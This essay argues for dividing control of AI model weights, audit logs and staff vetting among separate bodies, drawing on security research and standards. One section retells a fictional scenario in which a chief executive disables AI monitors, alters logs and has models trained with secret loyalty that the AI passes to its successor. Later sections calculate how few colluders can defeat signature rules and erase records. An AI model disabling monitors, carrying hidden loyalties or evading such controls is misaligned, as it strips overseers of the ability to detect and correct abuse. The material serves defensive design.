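# Dividing control of AI model weights, audit logs and personnel vetting among separate bodies

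## The three powers and the case for dividing them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its main asset after training is the model weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the computers to run them can use the model without the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, treats the weights as the critical thing to defend because they hold the results of huge spending on data, algorithms and computing power in a form that can be stolen.

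The developer's security staff hold three powers over the model weights. They control where the weights are stored and who may copy, run or change them, they keep the records of who did what, and they decide who deserves access. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single person or body can both commit and conceal an abuse alone. Here, it would split the three powers among a custodian to control the weights, a log keeper to receive and preserve the records, and a vetting authority to decide who gains or loses trusted status.

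Custody of weights does not cover a developer's techniques and design know-how, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. In a later report on protecting such insights, RAND judged them far harder to contain than weights, which a company can gather in one place and guard.

### One request, three powers

Suppose an engineer wants to copy a model to a new computing cluster because the old one is full. Most of the controls in this invented example come from published proposals.

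The vetting authority had decided how far to trust this engineer before the request arrived. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states, sorts staff into five levels. The lowest requires only baseline checks, while the top two require verified interviews with the candidate and with referees. Monitoring is more intensive at higher levels.

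The custodian then checks the engineer's level, the reason for the copy and whether the new cluster is suitable. In the draft standard, machines with direct access to the weights sit in "weight enclaves", isolated zones that run only tested and signed code, each inside a single building. Each enclave has a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth, and any transfer above the limit must travel on encrypted physical media, so moving a large model may mean carrying drives between buildings. The draft also requires two authorised people to approve any critical operation on the most sensitive models before it runs (dual authorization).

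The log keeper receives a record of who requested a copy of the weights, who approved it, what was copied and when. The record should also show whether anyone raised the bandwidth limit or silenced an alarm to let the copy go through, since a change of settings can matter more than the copy.

The record then goes back to the vetting authority. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach about insider risk from AI, mentions that access logs may contain signs of such risk. An engineer who made three copies when one was enough may have to explain the other two, and may lose access.

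A single security office could run all the controls that *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) assumes as the baseline for a generic frontier company: limits on outgoing bandwidth, multi-party access to the most sensitive assets, lists of permitted programs, hardware security keys, divided networks and central anomaly detection. The paper describes this baseline as meaningful but short of the maximum.

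Giving one office all three powers is dangerous if its head is dishonest. If he has only custody of the weights, he can make an illicit copy, but someone else holds the record of it. If he also controls the logs, he can make the copy without leaving a record, though a colleague may still notice something odd. If he controls vetting too, he can revoke that colleague's clearance. Combining logs and vetting is dangerous even without custody, because whoever holds both could invent a suspicious entry, use it to remove an honest custodian, and clear a more obliging replacement.

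### Thieves outside, a ruler inside

A company would build so powerful an office mostly to defend against outsiders. Thiergart and colleagues design against operations comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a state's infrastructure and budgets of up to $1 billion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier developers, and notes that a thief can run stolen weights without the safeguards that surround the public product. Against such opponents, a security office needs to be able to watch, refuse and exclude people quickly, often without giving its reasons.

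An insider bent on misuse would want these same abilities. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) addresses the risk that people within AI companies could use advanced internal models for bioweapons development or large-scale cyberattacks, and considers outsiders only where they collude with insiders. If the security office takes its orders from the chief executive, and the chief executive is the insider, then anything that extends the office's reach also extends his. The SL5 draft provides a small example. It adapts American intelligence rules for secure facilities, and has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit those facilities. This arrangement is practical for keeping foreign agents out but gives little protection against the officer's own employer.

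Making the office independent of the chief executive doesn't solve the problem either. An office that guards the weights, keeps the logs of their use, decides who may work on them and answers to nobody has most of what it would need to take the company's models for itself. Both dangers come from concentrating these three powers in one office, so the proposals below divide authority within the security system as well as strengthening it.

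### The chief executive who investigates insiders

The fullest published account of the danger from insiders is a work of fiction, the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. Alex Kastner wrote it in 2025, using the timeline from *AI 2027*, the same group's scenario of very fast AI progress.

By July 2027, AI systems do most of the research at a company called OpenBrain. Its chief executive expects the government to step in soon and sideline him. He wonders whether he could train the company's future models to be secretly loyal to him. He lacks the skill to do it himself and is afraid to ask his engineers for something so close to treason, but he has private access to a version of the company's Agent-3 model that never refuses a request and whose conversations aren't logged. He uses it to work out what the plan requires.

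The main obstacle to the plan is monitoring by copies of Agent-2 and Agent-3, which the company set up chiefly to catch spies and hackers. They watch the development pipeline and report anything suspicious to people on the security and alignment teams. The plan requires turning off some of these monitors, altering some logs, and gaining access to certain databases and computing clusters.

In August he goes ahead. He already holds many administrative permissions, some of which he collected over the previous month in case he decided to act. The company has recently discovered Chinese spies, so he uses a secret investigation into insider threats as a pretext. He picks out a handful of compliant people in security and alignment and has them quietly give him the permissions he still lacks. With oversight disabled, copies of Agent-3 train the company's models further on corrupted data, and the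 next model, Agent-4, carries the hidden loyalty in its weights. Later in the year the President creates an oversight committee, which takes away the chief executive's special access. This comes too late, because Agent-4 is already helping to build its successor and passes the loyalty on. Several committee members also consider seizing more power, but Agent-4 talks them out of it.

The chief executive uses all three powers in August, though nobody steals anything. He uses custody to change the weights without moving them, and he has the logging switched off. Vetting gives him a convincing excuse, because a hunt for insiders has to stay secret from insiders. That explains the unusual permission, the gap in the records and the request to tell no one. Such an inquiry would not look strange at a real company, since Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, guidance from an industry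 body, advises firms to run programmes that detect insider threats.

Kastner also notes in a footnote that Robert Oppenheimer lost his security clearance once the American government no longer needed him and he had started to oppose nuclear proliferation. Kastner cites this as a precedent for a government sidelining a technical leader, but it is equally a precedent for using clearance decisions against people who object.

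Kastner openly bases the story on several assumptions. The first is that developers have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend. The second is that checking what goals a system actually has remains harder, so nobody catches the plot. Kastner thinks the first may well be false and admits some tension between the two, because if nobody can tell what goals a system has, it is unclear how anyone knows it has the intended ones. Kastner also assumes that one company and one country hold a commanding lead, and that the chief executive is hungry for power and willing to act when an opening appears. Kastner leaves readers to judge that last assumption.

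Members of the AI Futures Project guess that the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20%, assuming humanity avoids a takeover by the AI systems themselves. For a reader who thinks such a takeover is as likely as not, the overall range is 1% to 10%. The estimate covers every way a chief executive could become dictator, not just this particular plot, and the team expects a higher number if small groups are included. When Kastner cross-posted the piece to a discussion forum, he called it one of a few plausible stories that seemed to him about equally likely. One commenter on the LessWrong copy doubted, with low confidence, that a loyal AI's subtle political manipulation could raise the odds of dictatorship more than tenfold.

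That doubt concerns the later chapters, where the chief executive comes to dominate national politics. The case for dividing security powers needs only the much less exotic August episode. An executive with too many permissions asks a handful of subordinates for a favour, gives a confidential-sounding reason, and they agree. A scenario can't establish whether real security staff would do the same, but one can imagine it happening without superintelligence.

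Kastner writes in another footnote that a more mature organisation would apply the principle of least privilege to its chief executive too, and would have more separation of duties and more multi-party authorization for access. In his closing notes, he also calls for tamper-proof oversight of all employees, ideally through a system of independent layers that no single human or AI fully understands.

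### Least privilege and the two keys

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, including least privilege. Two of the eight apply directly to the chief executive.

Least privilege means giving each program and each person only the access that their work requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations into the misuse of a privilege, because fewer programs hold that privilege. The principle applies regardless of rank. A chief executive has to decide which models to build and release, but does not need to be able to copy weights or switch off a monitor to do so.

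An audit of current permissions must also check who can change them. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a user, O'Hara, and a file X. To learn whether O'Hara could get at the file, an auditor must check whether he has access now, whether he can change the list of people with access, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. OpenBrain's chief executive starts August without all the permissions he needs, but gets them by pressuring the people who grant them. An audit that checked only his current permissions would have missed that possibility.

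The other principle is separation of privilege, which requires two or more independent conditions or approvals before an action can go ahead. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the observation to Roger Needham, explain it with a lock that needs two keys. Once the lock is shut, different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. Their examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that cannot be launched until two people have each sent the right order.

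The example depends on the word "different". If one person can promote or dismiss both employees who hold the keys, requiring two keys gives less protection than it appears to, and in the scenario the chief executive needs only submissive employees. So counting approvals is of little use without knowing whether the approvers share a superior who can appoint, pay, dismiss or command them both.

The same paper gives a reason for someone other than the custodian to keep the records. Some designers had suggested that a system could reliably record breaches instead of preventing them, much as a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet forces a thief to leave visible damage. Saltzer and Schroeder thought this worked poorly for computers, because break-ins rarely cause physical damage and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage, including any record of tampering stored inside the system.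 If the only log is on the custodian's own machines, whoever subverts the custodian also controls the log.

They offered these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that violates one deserves careful review but may turn out to be acceptable.

### Dividing the work by stage

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research group's report on how a few people could use advanced AI to seize a state, turns similar ideas into recommendations for AI developers. The underlying concern is that AI removes an old check on power. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse, and an AI workforce loyal to one person would not refuse. OpenBrain's chief executive, for example, can carry out his plot without human engineers if a few people are willing to give him access.

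For that reason Forethought wants security that holds against even the most senior insiders, who "might have or demand permissions" that let them misuse models. It suggests that access to models without guardrails should either run through interfaces that log and monitor use or require permission from several parties, and it adds that developers could avoid training such models at all. Against secret loyalties it recommends:

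- separation of duties, with different teams in charge of different stages of development, and with human teams keeping that control even after AI can do all the development work;
- review by several people of all code used in building a model;
- strong access controls on the weights and on the development process;
- a digital fingerprint of the weights, taken straight after training and stored in several safe places, so that regular checks can reveal any later change.

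The fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that someone trained into the model before the fingerprint was taken. Forethought also concedes that ordinary research involves constant fine-tuning, and that any round of it might produce a model that breaks the rules. It calls for more work on that problem.

Forethought recommends dividing AI development by stage, with a different team for each. Dividing custody, logs and vetting instead separates three powers that apply at every stage. A company could follow Forethought's advice and still have one security office that can unlock any team's systems, edit any team's records and revoke any team member's clearance. Conversely, a company could have three independent security bodies but a single team running all of development, and that team could train a hidden loyalty into the model using properly approved and logged access. Because the two divisions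 guard against different abuses, a developer worried about its own leadership would want both.

A brief search found no published proposal that puts custody, logs and vetting in three separate hands, though a longer search might. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) share the fear that power could accumulate undetected inside an AI company. They recommend tiered access to internal models and two dedicated bodies, an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team, to supervise how the company uses them. This divides oversight of deployment rather than control of custody, logs and vetting. Thiergart and colleagues specify strong vetting and dual authorization, which a three-way design could use.

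### Can a leader simply remove the safeguards?

One objection is that dividing these powers restrains only leaders who consent to it. A chief executive who can create a log keeper can also abolish it, and the leaders who most need restraining are the most likely to try. Forethought accepts much of this objection, acknowledging a real risk that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections on the way to seizing power.

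Forethought argues that safeguards can be made hard to remove. Some can't be removed by one side alone: a government can't rewrite the terms on which it buys an AI system, and a company can't cancel government oversight. Others give power or information to people who would lose out if the safeguards were removed and who could band together to resist. Safeguards that take little of researchers' time are also harder to abolish in the name of productivity, which is a reason to make them efficient early. Forethought also argues that nobody knows today who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have an interest in rules that would bind whoever that turns out to be.

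The remaining argument is that many people who would take power if it fell into their hands may never set out to get it, so denying them an easy opening could prevent most attempts, even if a determined leader could still force his way through. Forethought offers no data for this, and it is hard to know what data would test it. But the argument fits OpenBrain's chief executive rather well. He starts by wondering whether taking power is possible, and grows more convinced as he sees that it might work and that he could plausibly deny it.

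Deniability seems to me the wrong thing for a sceptic to overlook.

A leader who holds all three powers can suspend them by privately instructing subordinates. If an outside body keeps the logs, he has to ask it to stop or cut it off, and either act leaves evidence with people he does not employ. He may still do it, but he would be acting openly against parties with some power to respond. The plan in the scenario depended on nobody noticing until Agent-4 was finished.

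## How a separation is specified and tested

A developer that wants to divide the three powers must write down what nobody may do alone, then check that its systems' permissions match those rules. Most of the method comes from ordinary business computing, where the concern was fraud.

### Who certifies the procedure, and who runs it

David Clark and David Wilson set out the classic model in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). In the model, users can change important data only by running approved procedures, which Clark and Wilson called transformation procedures.

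Li, Tripunitara and Bizri explain in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* why the model also needs separation of duties. Approved procedures keep a computer's data internally consistent, but the computer usually cannot observe the outside world. They use Clark and Wilson's example of buying goods, which involves placing the order, checking the invoice against it, confirming that the goods arrived, and authorising payment. Software can compare the invoice with the order, but it cannot check whether the goods are in the warehouse. If different people do the steps, a false entry by one is likely to conflict with an honest entry by another.

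In an AI company, the weights would be the controlled data, and copying a model to another cluster would be an approved procedure. The procedure can check the engineer's clearance, require a second signature and send a record to the log keeper. It can't track what happens to a box of encrypted drives between two buildings, so someone who did not pack the box has to count the drives when it arrives.

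Somebody also has to certify that the copying procedure does what it should, and under Clark and Wilson's rule, that person may not run it. An engineer who could do both might certify a version that skips the record and then use it. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, found that Clark and Wilson's model had no place for the certifier's identity, so the security administrator had to remember the rule and enforce it by hand. Administrators also maintained the rest of the separation by hand, and because the job was difficult, they rarely repeated it. A developer whose copying tools change often would do better to store the certifier's name in the system, where a program can compare it with the name of whoever runs the tool.

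Clark and Wilson also suggested randomly choosing the people who carry out an operation, so that conspirators could not count on working together. Suppose a company has twelve custodians, and when one makes a request, the second signer is picked at random from the other eleven. A dishonest custodian with one accomplice among them has a 1 in 11 chance of getting that accomplice. He can withdraw the request and try again, but each time he fails, a colleague sees the request and may become suspicious.

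### Holding two roles and using two roles

Most later work assumes role-based access control, in which a system attaches permissions to roles and people get them by holding a role. Static separation forbids anyone from holding both of two roles, so a custodian who can request copies can never approve one. Dynamic separation lets a person hold both roles but not use both on the same transaction, so any custodian may request or approve copies but may not approve his own request.

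Simon and Zurko considered static separation too rigid for most real organisations, where people often have legitimate reasons to act in both roles. They collected several dynamic alternatives:

- the simplest lets a person hold both roles but not have both active at once;
- an object-based rule stops a person acting on any item that he has acted on before;
- an operational rule lets roles share members as long as the permissions in those roles do not add up to a complete business task;
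- a history-based rule lets a person do every kind of step, but never all the steps on the same item.

The simplest alternative, which only bars a person from using both roles in the same session, is nearly useless for guarding weights. Li and colleagues show that a person can log in under one role, do half the task, log out, then log in under the other role and finish it. They argue that such a rule serves least privilege, since it limits the damage one session can do. The American standard for role-based access control nevertheless calls it dynamic separation of duty. A developer buying software with that feature should find out whether it keeps a record of a custodian's copy requests after he logs out.

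Static separation can also fail. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob places an order, then loses permission to order and gains permission to authorise payments. He can now pay for his own order, though he never held both permissions at once. Likewise, a custodian could copy the weights on Monday, transfer to the log keeper's staff on Tuesday and delete Monday's record. Li and colleagues suggest clearing a person's open tasks before revoking the permission, or keeping a history for those tasks. Neither works very well for stolen weights, because the copy stays valuable long after the task is closed. A stricter rule would bar former custodians from administering any records from their time in that job.

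Dynamic rules suit work inside the custodian, where twelve people can share the jobs of requesting and approving. They are riskier between the custodian and the log keeper, because they depend on a record of who did what, and anyone who can edit that record can evade them. This is a good reason to separate the three powers statically, despite the rigidity that bothered Simon and Zurko.

### How hard is a policy to check?

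Li and colleagues define static separation precisely. A policy specifies the permissions p₁, …, pₙ that a sensitive task needs, and a number k, where 1 < k ≤ n. The system is safe if no k−1 users together have all n permissions.

This gives a way to calculate the smallest sufficient coalition, the fewest people who could carry out an abuse and leave no usable record. If the list of permissions includes erasing the record, the size of this coalition is the largest k for which the system is still safe.

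The purchasing example shows why an auditor has to look at groups of employees. The policy requires at least three people to complete the task, and different people for ordering and paying. Alice belongs to the warehouse and finance roles, so she can confirm deliveries and authorise payments. Bob belongs to the accounting and quality roles, so he can handle invoices and place orders. Neither can both order and pay, but together they hold all four permissions, so they can complete the task without the required third person. An auditor who examined one employee at a time would miss this.

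Checking such a policy is coNP-complete in general. An auditor can quickly confirm that a given group violates the policy, but no known method can always rule out such groups quickly in a large system. Li and colleagues prove that the check is coNP-complete by showing that it is at least as hard as the set covering problem, which asks whether a limited number of sets can cover every item on a list.

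Despite this result, a straightforward check will usually be practical, because its running time grows exponentially only in k, and a developer's k will usually be small. In a company with 200 people on its access lists, a policy with k = 2 means examining 200 individuals. With k = 4, it means examining about 1.3 million groups of three, which is easy for a computer. The check becomes infeasible only at around k = 11, which would mean examining about 22 quadrillion groups of ten.

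Role-based systems usually enforce something simpler, a list of roles that no one person may combine. Checking that staff obey the list is fast, because the program looks at one person at a time. But the list is meant to enforce a policy, and Li and colleagues show that checking whether it does is coNP-complete too. This holds even when the list only forbids pairs of roles and the policy only requires that no single person can do the whole task. Their practical workaround is to translate the question into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing programs often solve well.

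A list of roles that no one may combine can also stop working when everyone follows it. Suppose a developer lets its log administrators export weights to help with debugging. A log administrator can now copy a model and delete the record without breaking any rule about combining roles. The developer therefore has to check the separation again when it changes what a role permits, as well as when it hires or moves people.

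Li and colleagues also assume that having one permission never implies having another. That is reasonable for ordering and invoicing, but it fails for anyone who can assign roles, because that person in effect has every permission they could give themselves. Jaeger and Tidswell (2001) note that some role-based models are built on the assumption that an administrator may not be fully trusted. A developer checking its own separation should make the same assumption and count the permissions a person could obtain as well as those they already have.

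### What AC-5 requires

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue published by the American standards agency NIST, covers separation of duties in control AC-5. The control requires an organisation to identify and document the duties of individuals that need separating, and to define access authorisations that support the separation. The organisation chooses which duties to separate, so a company can comply even if its choice is weak.

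In the discussion beneath the control, NIST advises that security staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. This is almost the same as the division between custodian and log keeper. NIST's examples do not include vetting. It also warns that violations can span several systems, and tells organisations to consider all their systems together. For example, an engineer might have a harmless-looking permission on the storage system and another on the logging system, under two different account names, and only a combined review would connect them.

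AC-5 separates individuals or roles and is meant to reduce wrongdoing committed without collusion. Two administrators who sit at adjacent desks and report to the same manager can satisfy it.

Stronger controls exist in the same catalogue, but American cloud providers don't necessarily have to adopt them. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* lists the access controls in each baseline of FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use. AC-5 is in the baselines for Classes C and D but not Class B. None of the three includes dual authorization. They also omit mandatory access control, which stops people who have access from passing their privileges to others or changing the access rules. Even mandatory access control lets an organisation exempt people it names, and a security chief is an obvious candidate.

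### The three pairs

AC-5's advice covers one pair of powers, but a developer has three pairs to consider. The table below is an illustration based on the definitions of the powers, not a published scheme.

| Powers in the same hands | What the holder can do | What the remaining body can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Custody and logs | Copy the weights without leaving a record | The vetting authority can dismiss people, but has no record pointing to the culprit |
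| Custody and vetting | Fill the custodian's posts with loyal people | The log keeper still has a true record, but must find someone else to act on it |
| Logs and vetting | Select or suppress evidence against staff | The custodian can refuse an improper copy until its honest staff lose their clearance |

Custody and logs is the most familiar pair, and the most direct route to theft. The other two are slower.

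If any two of twelve custodians can approve a copy of the weights, someone who controls both custody and vetting can get one approved by appointing two loyal custodians, even if the other ten are honest. The log keeper would record the copy correctly and would normally send the record to the vetting authority. Because the vetting authority is a party to the abuse in this case, the log keeper needs somewhere else to send it.

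Someone who controls both the audit logs and personnel vetting can remove a stubborn custodian without forging any records. Over a year, most custodians will mistype a command, approve something too quickly or open the wrong directory. The person who chooses which lapses to examine and then judges them can use them against that custodian while overlooking the same lapses in a friend. This is harder to prove than forgery because all the records are genuine.

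### How many people does it take?

Suppose an AI company requires two of its twelve custodians to sign before a copy of the weights can leave the enclave. Any one of its four log administrators can delete records, and no custodian is also a log administrator. The company wants to prevent an illicit copy that leaves no usable record.

Two custodians can make the copy and one log administrator can erase it from the records, so three people suffice. An auditor who checked only permissions would wrongly count two, because one custodian has permission to sign and one log administrator has permission to delete. The requirement for a second signature from a different person is a dynamic rule, which the auditor has to count separately.

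If the company's security chief can grant himself any role, he can copy the weights without an accomplice. He creates two custodian accounts, signs with each, makes himself a log administrator, and deletes the records of the copy and the new accounts. The two-signature rule doesn't stop him because it only requires signatures from two accounts, not two people. Simon and Zurko acknowledged this limit in their own system, which had no internal way to verify that all of one person's accounts were linked. They left administrators to establish that by other means, which fails here because the security chief is the administrator.

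Suppose instead that deleting a record needs two log administrators, that a different body appoints them, and that nobody in either body can grant themselves a role or a second account. Then four people must take part, two custodians and two log administrators.

The last condition is easy to overlook because the staff lists and signature rules look the same whether or not it is met. If the head of each body can grant himself any role within it, the security chief can supply both custodian signatures and the head of the log keeper can make both deletions, so two people are enough to defeat the separation.

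| Arrangement | Needed from custody | Needed from logs | Smallest sufficient coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two custodians sign, one log administrator can delete | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| One security chief can grant himself every role | the chief | the chief | 1 |
| Deletion needs two, a different body appoints them, and nobody can grant himself a role | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| As in the row above, but each head can grant himself every role in his own body | 1 | 1 | 2 |

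These totals are correct only if the easiest route has been found. NIST's catalogue lists choosing which events a system records as a security function, alongside setting up accounts and access permissions. If one log administrator can switch off the recording of copies, nobody needs to delete anything afterwards, and the number of people who must collude under the third arrangement falls from four to three. The developer has to work out how many people each way of leaving no record would require, and use the smallest number.

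The number of possible coalitions can also grow while the size of the coalition needed stays the same. In the first arrangement, 264 different groups of three could do it (66 pairs of custodians, each with any of four log administrators). If the company expands to twenty custodians, three people still suffice, but there are 760 such groups. How likely any of them is to form depends on the people and their incentives.

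### The common-superior test

Separating individuals increases the number of people who must take part in an abuse, while separating bodies is meant to increase the number of superiors who must go along with it. The second and fourth arrangements show that separation between individuals can fail when superiors can grant themselves roles, but removing that ability is not enough to make the separation secure.

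Suppose that, in the arrangement that needs four people, both bodies report to the chief executive, who can't sign for a copy or delete a record himself. He tells two custodians that a confidential partner needs the model, and he tells two log administrators that the log entry reveals a secret negotiation and must be deleted. The four carry out the abuse without knowing its purpose. If a custodian refuses, the chief executive can move him to another job and ask the next one. The calculation still gives four, which measures how well the company is protected against its custodians and log administrators but is a poor measure of its protection against the chief executive.

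An older commercial system had the same weakness on a smaller scale. Simon and Zurko describe a study by Nash and Poland of a portable device for authorising transactions. The device needed approval from one officer in each of two separate groups, and each day a manager chose which officers would serve. The device kept the roles of manager and officer separate, but its documentation suggested that small companies could let one person hold both. A manager who was also an officer could then approve a transaction for one group and choose who approved it for the other.

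To test for a common superior, a developer can list everyone who can appoint, pay, dismiss or command the head of each body, then repeat this for everyone listed until the lists overlap or no one is left to add. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the same kind of search for file permissions. If the lists overlap, the person or body they share is a common superior, and the developer can't rely on the separation to protect against it.

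Any two departments of one company ultimately report to the same chief executive or board, so dividing the powers between departments protects only against employees. Protecting against the chief executive requires at least one holder of these powers whose post and pay he does not control. An outside firm hired to keep the logs may not meet this requirement, because he still controls its pay if he can cancel the contract whenever he likes. Hiring the firm is still an improvement, since he would have to cancel the contract openly.

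A common superior is also less dangerous when it is a group that must agree before it can act. If the lists meet at a nine-member board that decides by majority, five directors have to support the abuse before the board can order it, which is more than the four people who could carry it out directly. That protection disappears if the board has delegated the power to hire and fire to its chief executive, as boards commonly do. The developer should therefore apply the test to the people who can use each power in practice, not only to those shown as holding it on the organisation chart.

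## Dividing custody of the weights

Even when a company's staff lists pass every check, one custodian may still be able to copy the weights. How far a developer can divide custody depends on whether the weights are in storage or in use. While they are encrypted in storage, the developer can split the decryption key among several people. Once they are loaded into accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, they are normally held in readable form, so whoever controls the machine can read them without the other people's parts of the key.

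The table is an illustration, built from controls that developers and standards bodies already describe.

| Stage | What several parties can control jointly | What a single operator may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The decryption key and each request to use it | Delete the encrypted files or withhold them |
| Training | The code, the start of a run, and which saved version goes further | Read or alter the weights on the running machines |
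| Internal use | Direct access to the weights, and the tools that may load them | Misuse the model through a permitted tool |
| Public service | The release of a version, the serving software and the limit on outgoing data | Copy the weights from a machine whose protections fail |

### Two approvals for stored weights

Encrypting stored weights is standard advice, and RAND lists it among its controls for model weights. Encryption helps divide custody because the key is small, which makes it much easier to lock up or split than the weights file. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, while the key that encrypts it may be only 32 bytes long.

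A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that creates keys and uses them internally. Staff send it something to decrypt or sign and get back only the result. Administrators can set it to work only when several people present their own smart cards. These modules are too slow to decrypt terabytes, so companies commonly encrypt the data with a working key and encrypt that key with another that stays in the module. A server that needs the weights sends the module a request to decrypt the working key. The module can log or reject the request, but once the server has the working key, the module can't revoke it.

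Somebody must still decide when the module should agree. Dual authorization, also called two-person control, gives that decision to two people. In 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommended a version of this to other AI companies in *Frontier Model Security*. In that version, nobody has standing access to critical production systems. Anyone who needs access must ask a coworker for it, giving a business reason, and gets it only for a limited time. Anthropic thought even small laboratories could manage this.

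Two years later, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the company's automated system for controlling access to its own weights. An employee who needs access authenticates with a physical security key, gives a justification, and gets authorization from a second party at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

Approving access is a looser control than approving an action. The second person agrees that a colleague may have access for, say, four hours to repair a storage fault, but does not necessarily approve each command the colleague types. A stricter system would have the second person approve one operation, such as copying a named model to a named cluster, and would run that operation without giving either person a general login. Engineers would dislike this, with some reason, because faults often need repairs that nobody has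 prepared in advance.

The second party also appears to be a colleague. The 2023 post describes staff asking a coworker for approval, and Anthropic's plans from October 2024 mention employee approval. Two colleagues have a common superior. NIST suggests rotating approval duty among staff, which makes collusion between friends harder, but the two employees would still have a common superior.

### Splitting a key among three people

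Dual authorization depends on software that counts approvals, so an administrator who can change that software can alter the count. Secret sharing relies on arithmetic instead. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes a k-of-n threshold scheme, which divides a secret among n holders so that any k of them can recover it, while k−1 learn nothing about it.

Adi Shamir's 1979 paper "How to Share a Secret" opens with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their papers in a cabinet that can be opened only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

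Shamir's method uses the fact that two points fix a line and one point does not. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The person who sets up the scheme, called the dealer, picks a slope at random, in this case 3, and uses the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11).

The three shares are points on the line:

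- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 16, which leaves 5

If the first two holders meet, they subtract their shares to get the slope: 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. They then subtract the slope from the first share to move back from x = 1 to x = 0, which gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The first holder alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. Every possible secret from 0 to 10 fits that point with exactly one slope (a secret of 4 would need a slope of 6, for example), so the first holder can't rule any of them out. A real system uses a far larger prime than 11. To require more than two holders, it uses a curve of higher degree, since it takes three points to fix a parabola and four to fix a cubic.

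The mathematics is sound, but the protection depends on how people use it. Shamir pointed out that a company could give its president three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, and require any three shares to sign a cheque. The president could then conveniently sign alone. The same arrangement for model weights would let one person control them, which dividing custody is meant to prevent, so an auditor has to count the people who hold shares as well as the shares.

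The dealer also has the whole secret, as does any ordinary computer on which the holders reassemble it. The holders can do without a dealer by generating the key jointly. With some kinds of key, they can also avoid reassembling it, because each holder can compute part of a decryption without revealing a share. A developer that buys a "split key" system should find out whether the complete key ever exists in one place and, if so, who runs the machine that holds it.

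Splitting a key also does nothing about copies that someone has already decrypted. Suppose two of three holders combine their shares on Monday so that a server can decrypt a model, and an engineer copies the decrypted files. On Tuesday the holders can destroy their shares, re-encrypt the original and require five of seven shares to decrypt it, but the engineer's copy will still work. Because the threshold only restricts decryption, it protects a developer that decrypts its weights every day much less than one that does so twice a year.

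### The internet's root key

A well-known example of divided custody is the root key of the internet's naming system. The system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and a chain of digital signatures ending at the root key lets computers check that a translation is genuine. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates the system, keeps the root key in hardware security modules at two sites, one in Virginia and one in California. About four times a year, it holds a filmed ceremony where staff and outsiders use the root key to sign the working keys for the coming quarter.

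In the arrangement ICANN set up in 2010, a ceremony administrator leads the group through a written script, and an internal witness notes every departure from it. Two safe controllers each open one safe. One safe holds the modules, and the other holds the smart cards that activate them. Outsiders called crypto officers hold the physical keys to the deposit boxes that contain the cards. Each site has seven crypto officers, and three of them must take part before a module will work. A separate group of seven outsiders holds shares of the key that protects the backups, and five of them must take part in any recovery. ICANN drew the outsiders from the internet's technical community and excluded people who worked for ICANN, the US Department of Commerce, or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.

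Three crypto officers can do nothing without the staff who let them in and open the safes. The staff might be able to act without the officers, because the officers' cards stay in ICANN's building, in deposit boxes that could be drilled open. But the officers would find the broken locks and torn tamper-evident bags at the next ceremony. Using crypto officers from outside ICANN therefore makes abuse by ICANN hard to hide, which may be a more realistic goal than making it impossible.

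ICANN also had to postpone a ceremony planned for 12 February 2020 in California, because staff found during maintenance the day before that they couldn't open one of the safes. A locksmith drilled it open, and the ceremony took place on 16 February. The delay did no damage, since the existing signatures were still valid for weeks.

Then the pandemic stopped the outsiders from travelling. For the April ceremony, several of them sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN, whose staff did the work while the key holders watched remotely. The staff produced enough signatures for nine months instead of three, to avoid another ceremony soon. The decision was sensible and everyone could see what was happening, but it meant that ICANN's staff briefly held, in one building, what the threshold normally keeps apart.

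Using a key to protect model weights is harder than using the root key, which is needed for only a few hours each quarter and never has to leave its module in readable form. A commercial model's weights have to stay decrypted all day on many machines.

### Training and internal use

A training run changes the weights at every step, across thousands of accelerators, so no committee can approve each step. Several parties can, however, jointly control the code and data that go into the run, the decision to start it, and whether to release or further train the copies it saves at intervals. Forethought's advice to have several people review all the code behind a model is one form of this joint control.

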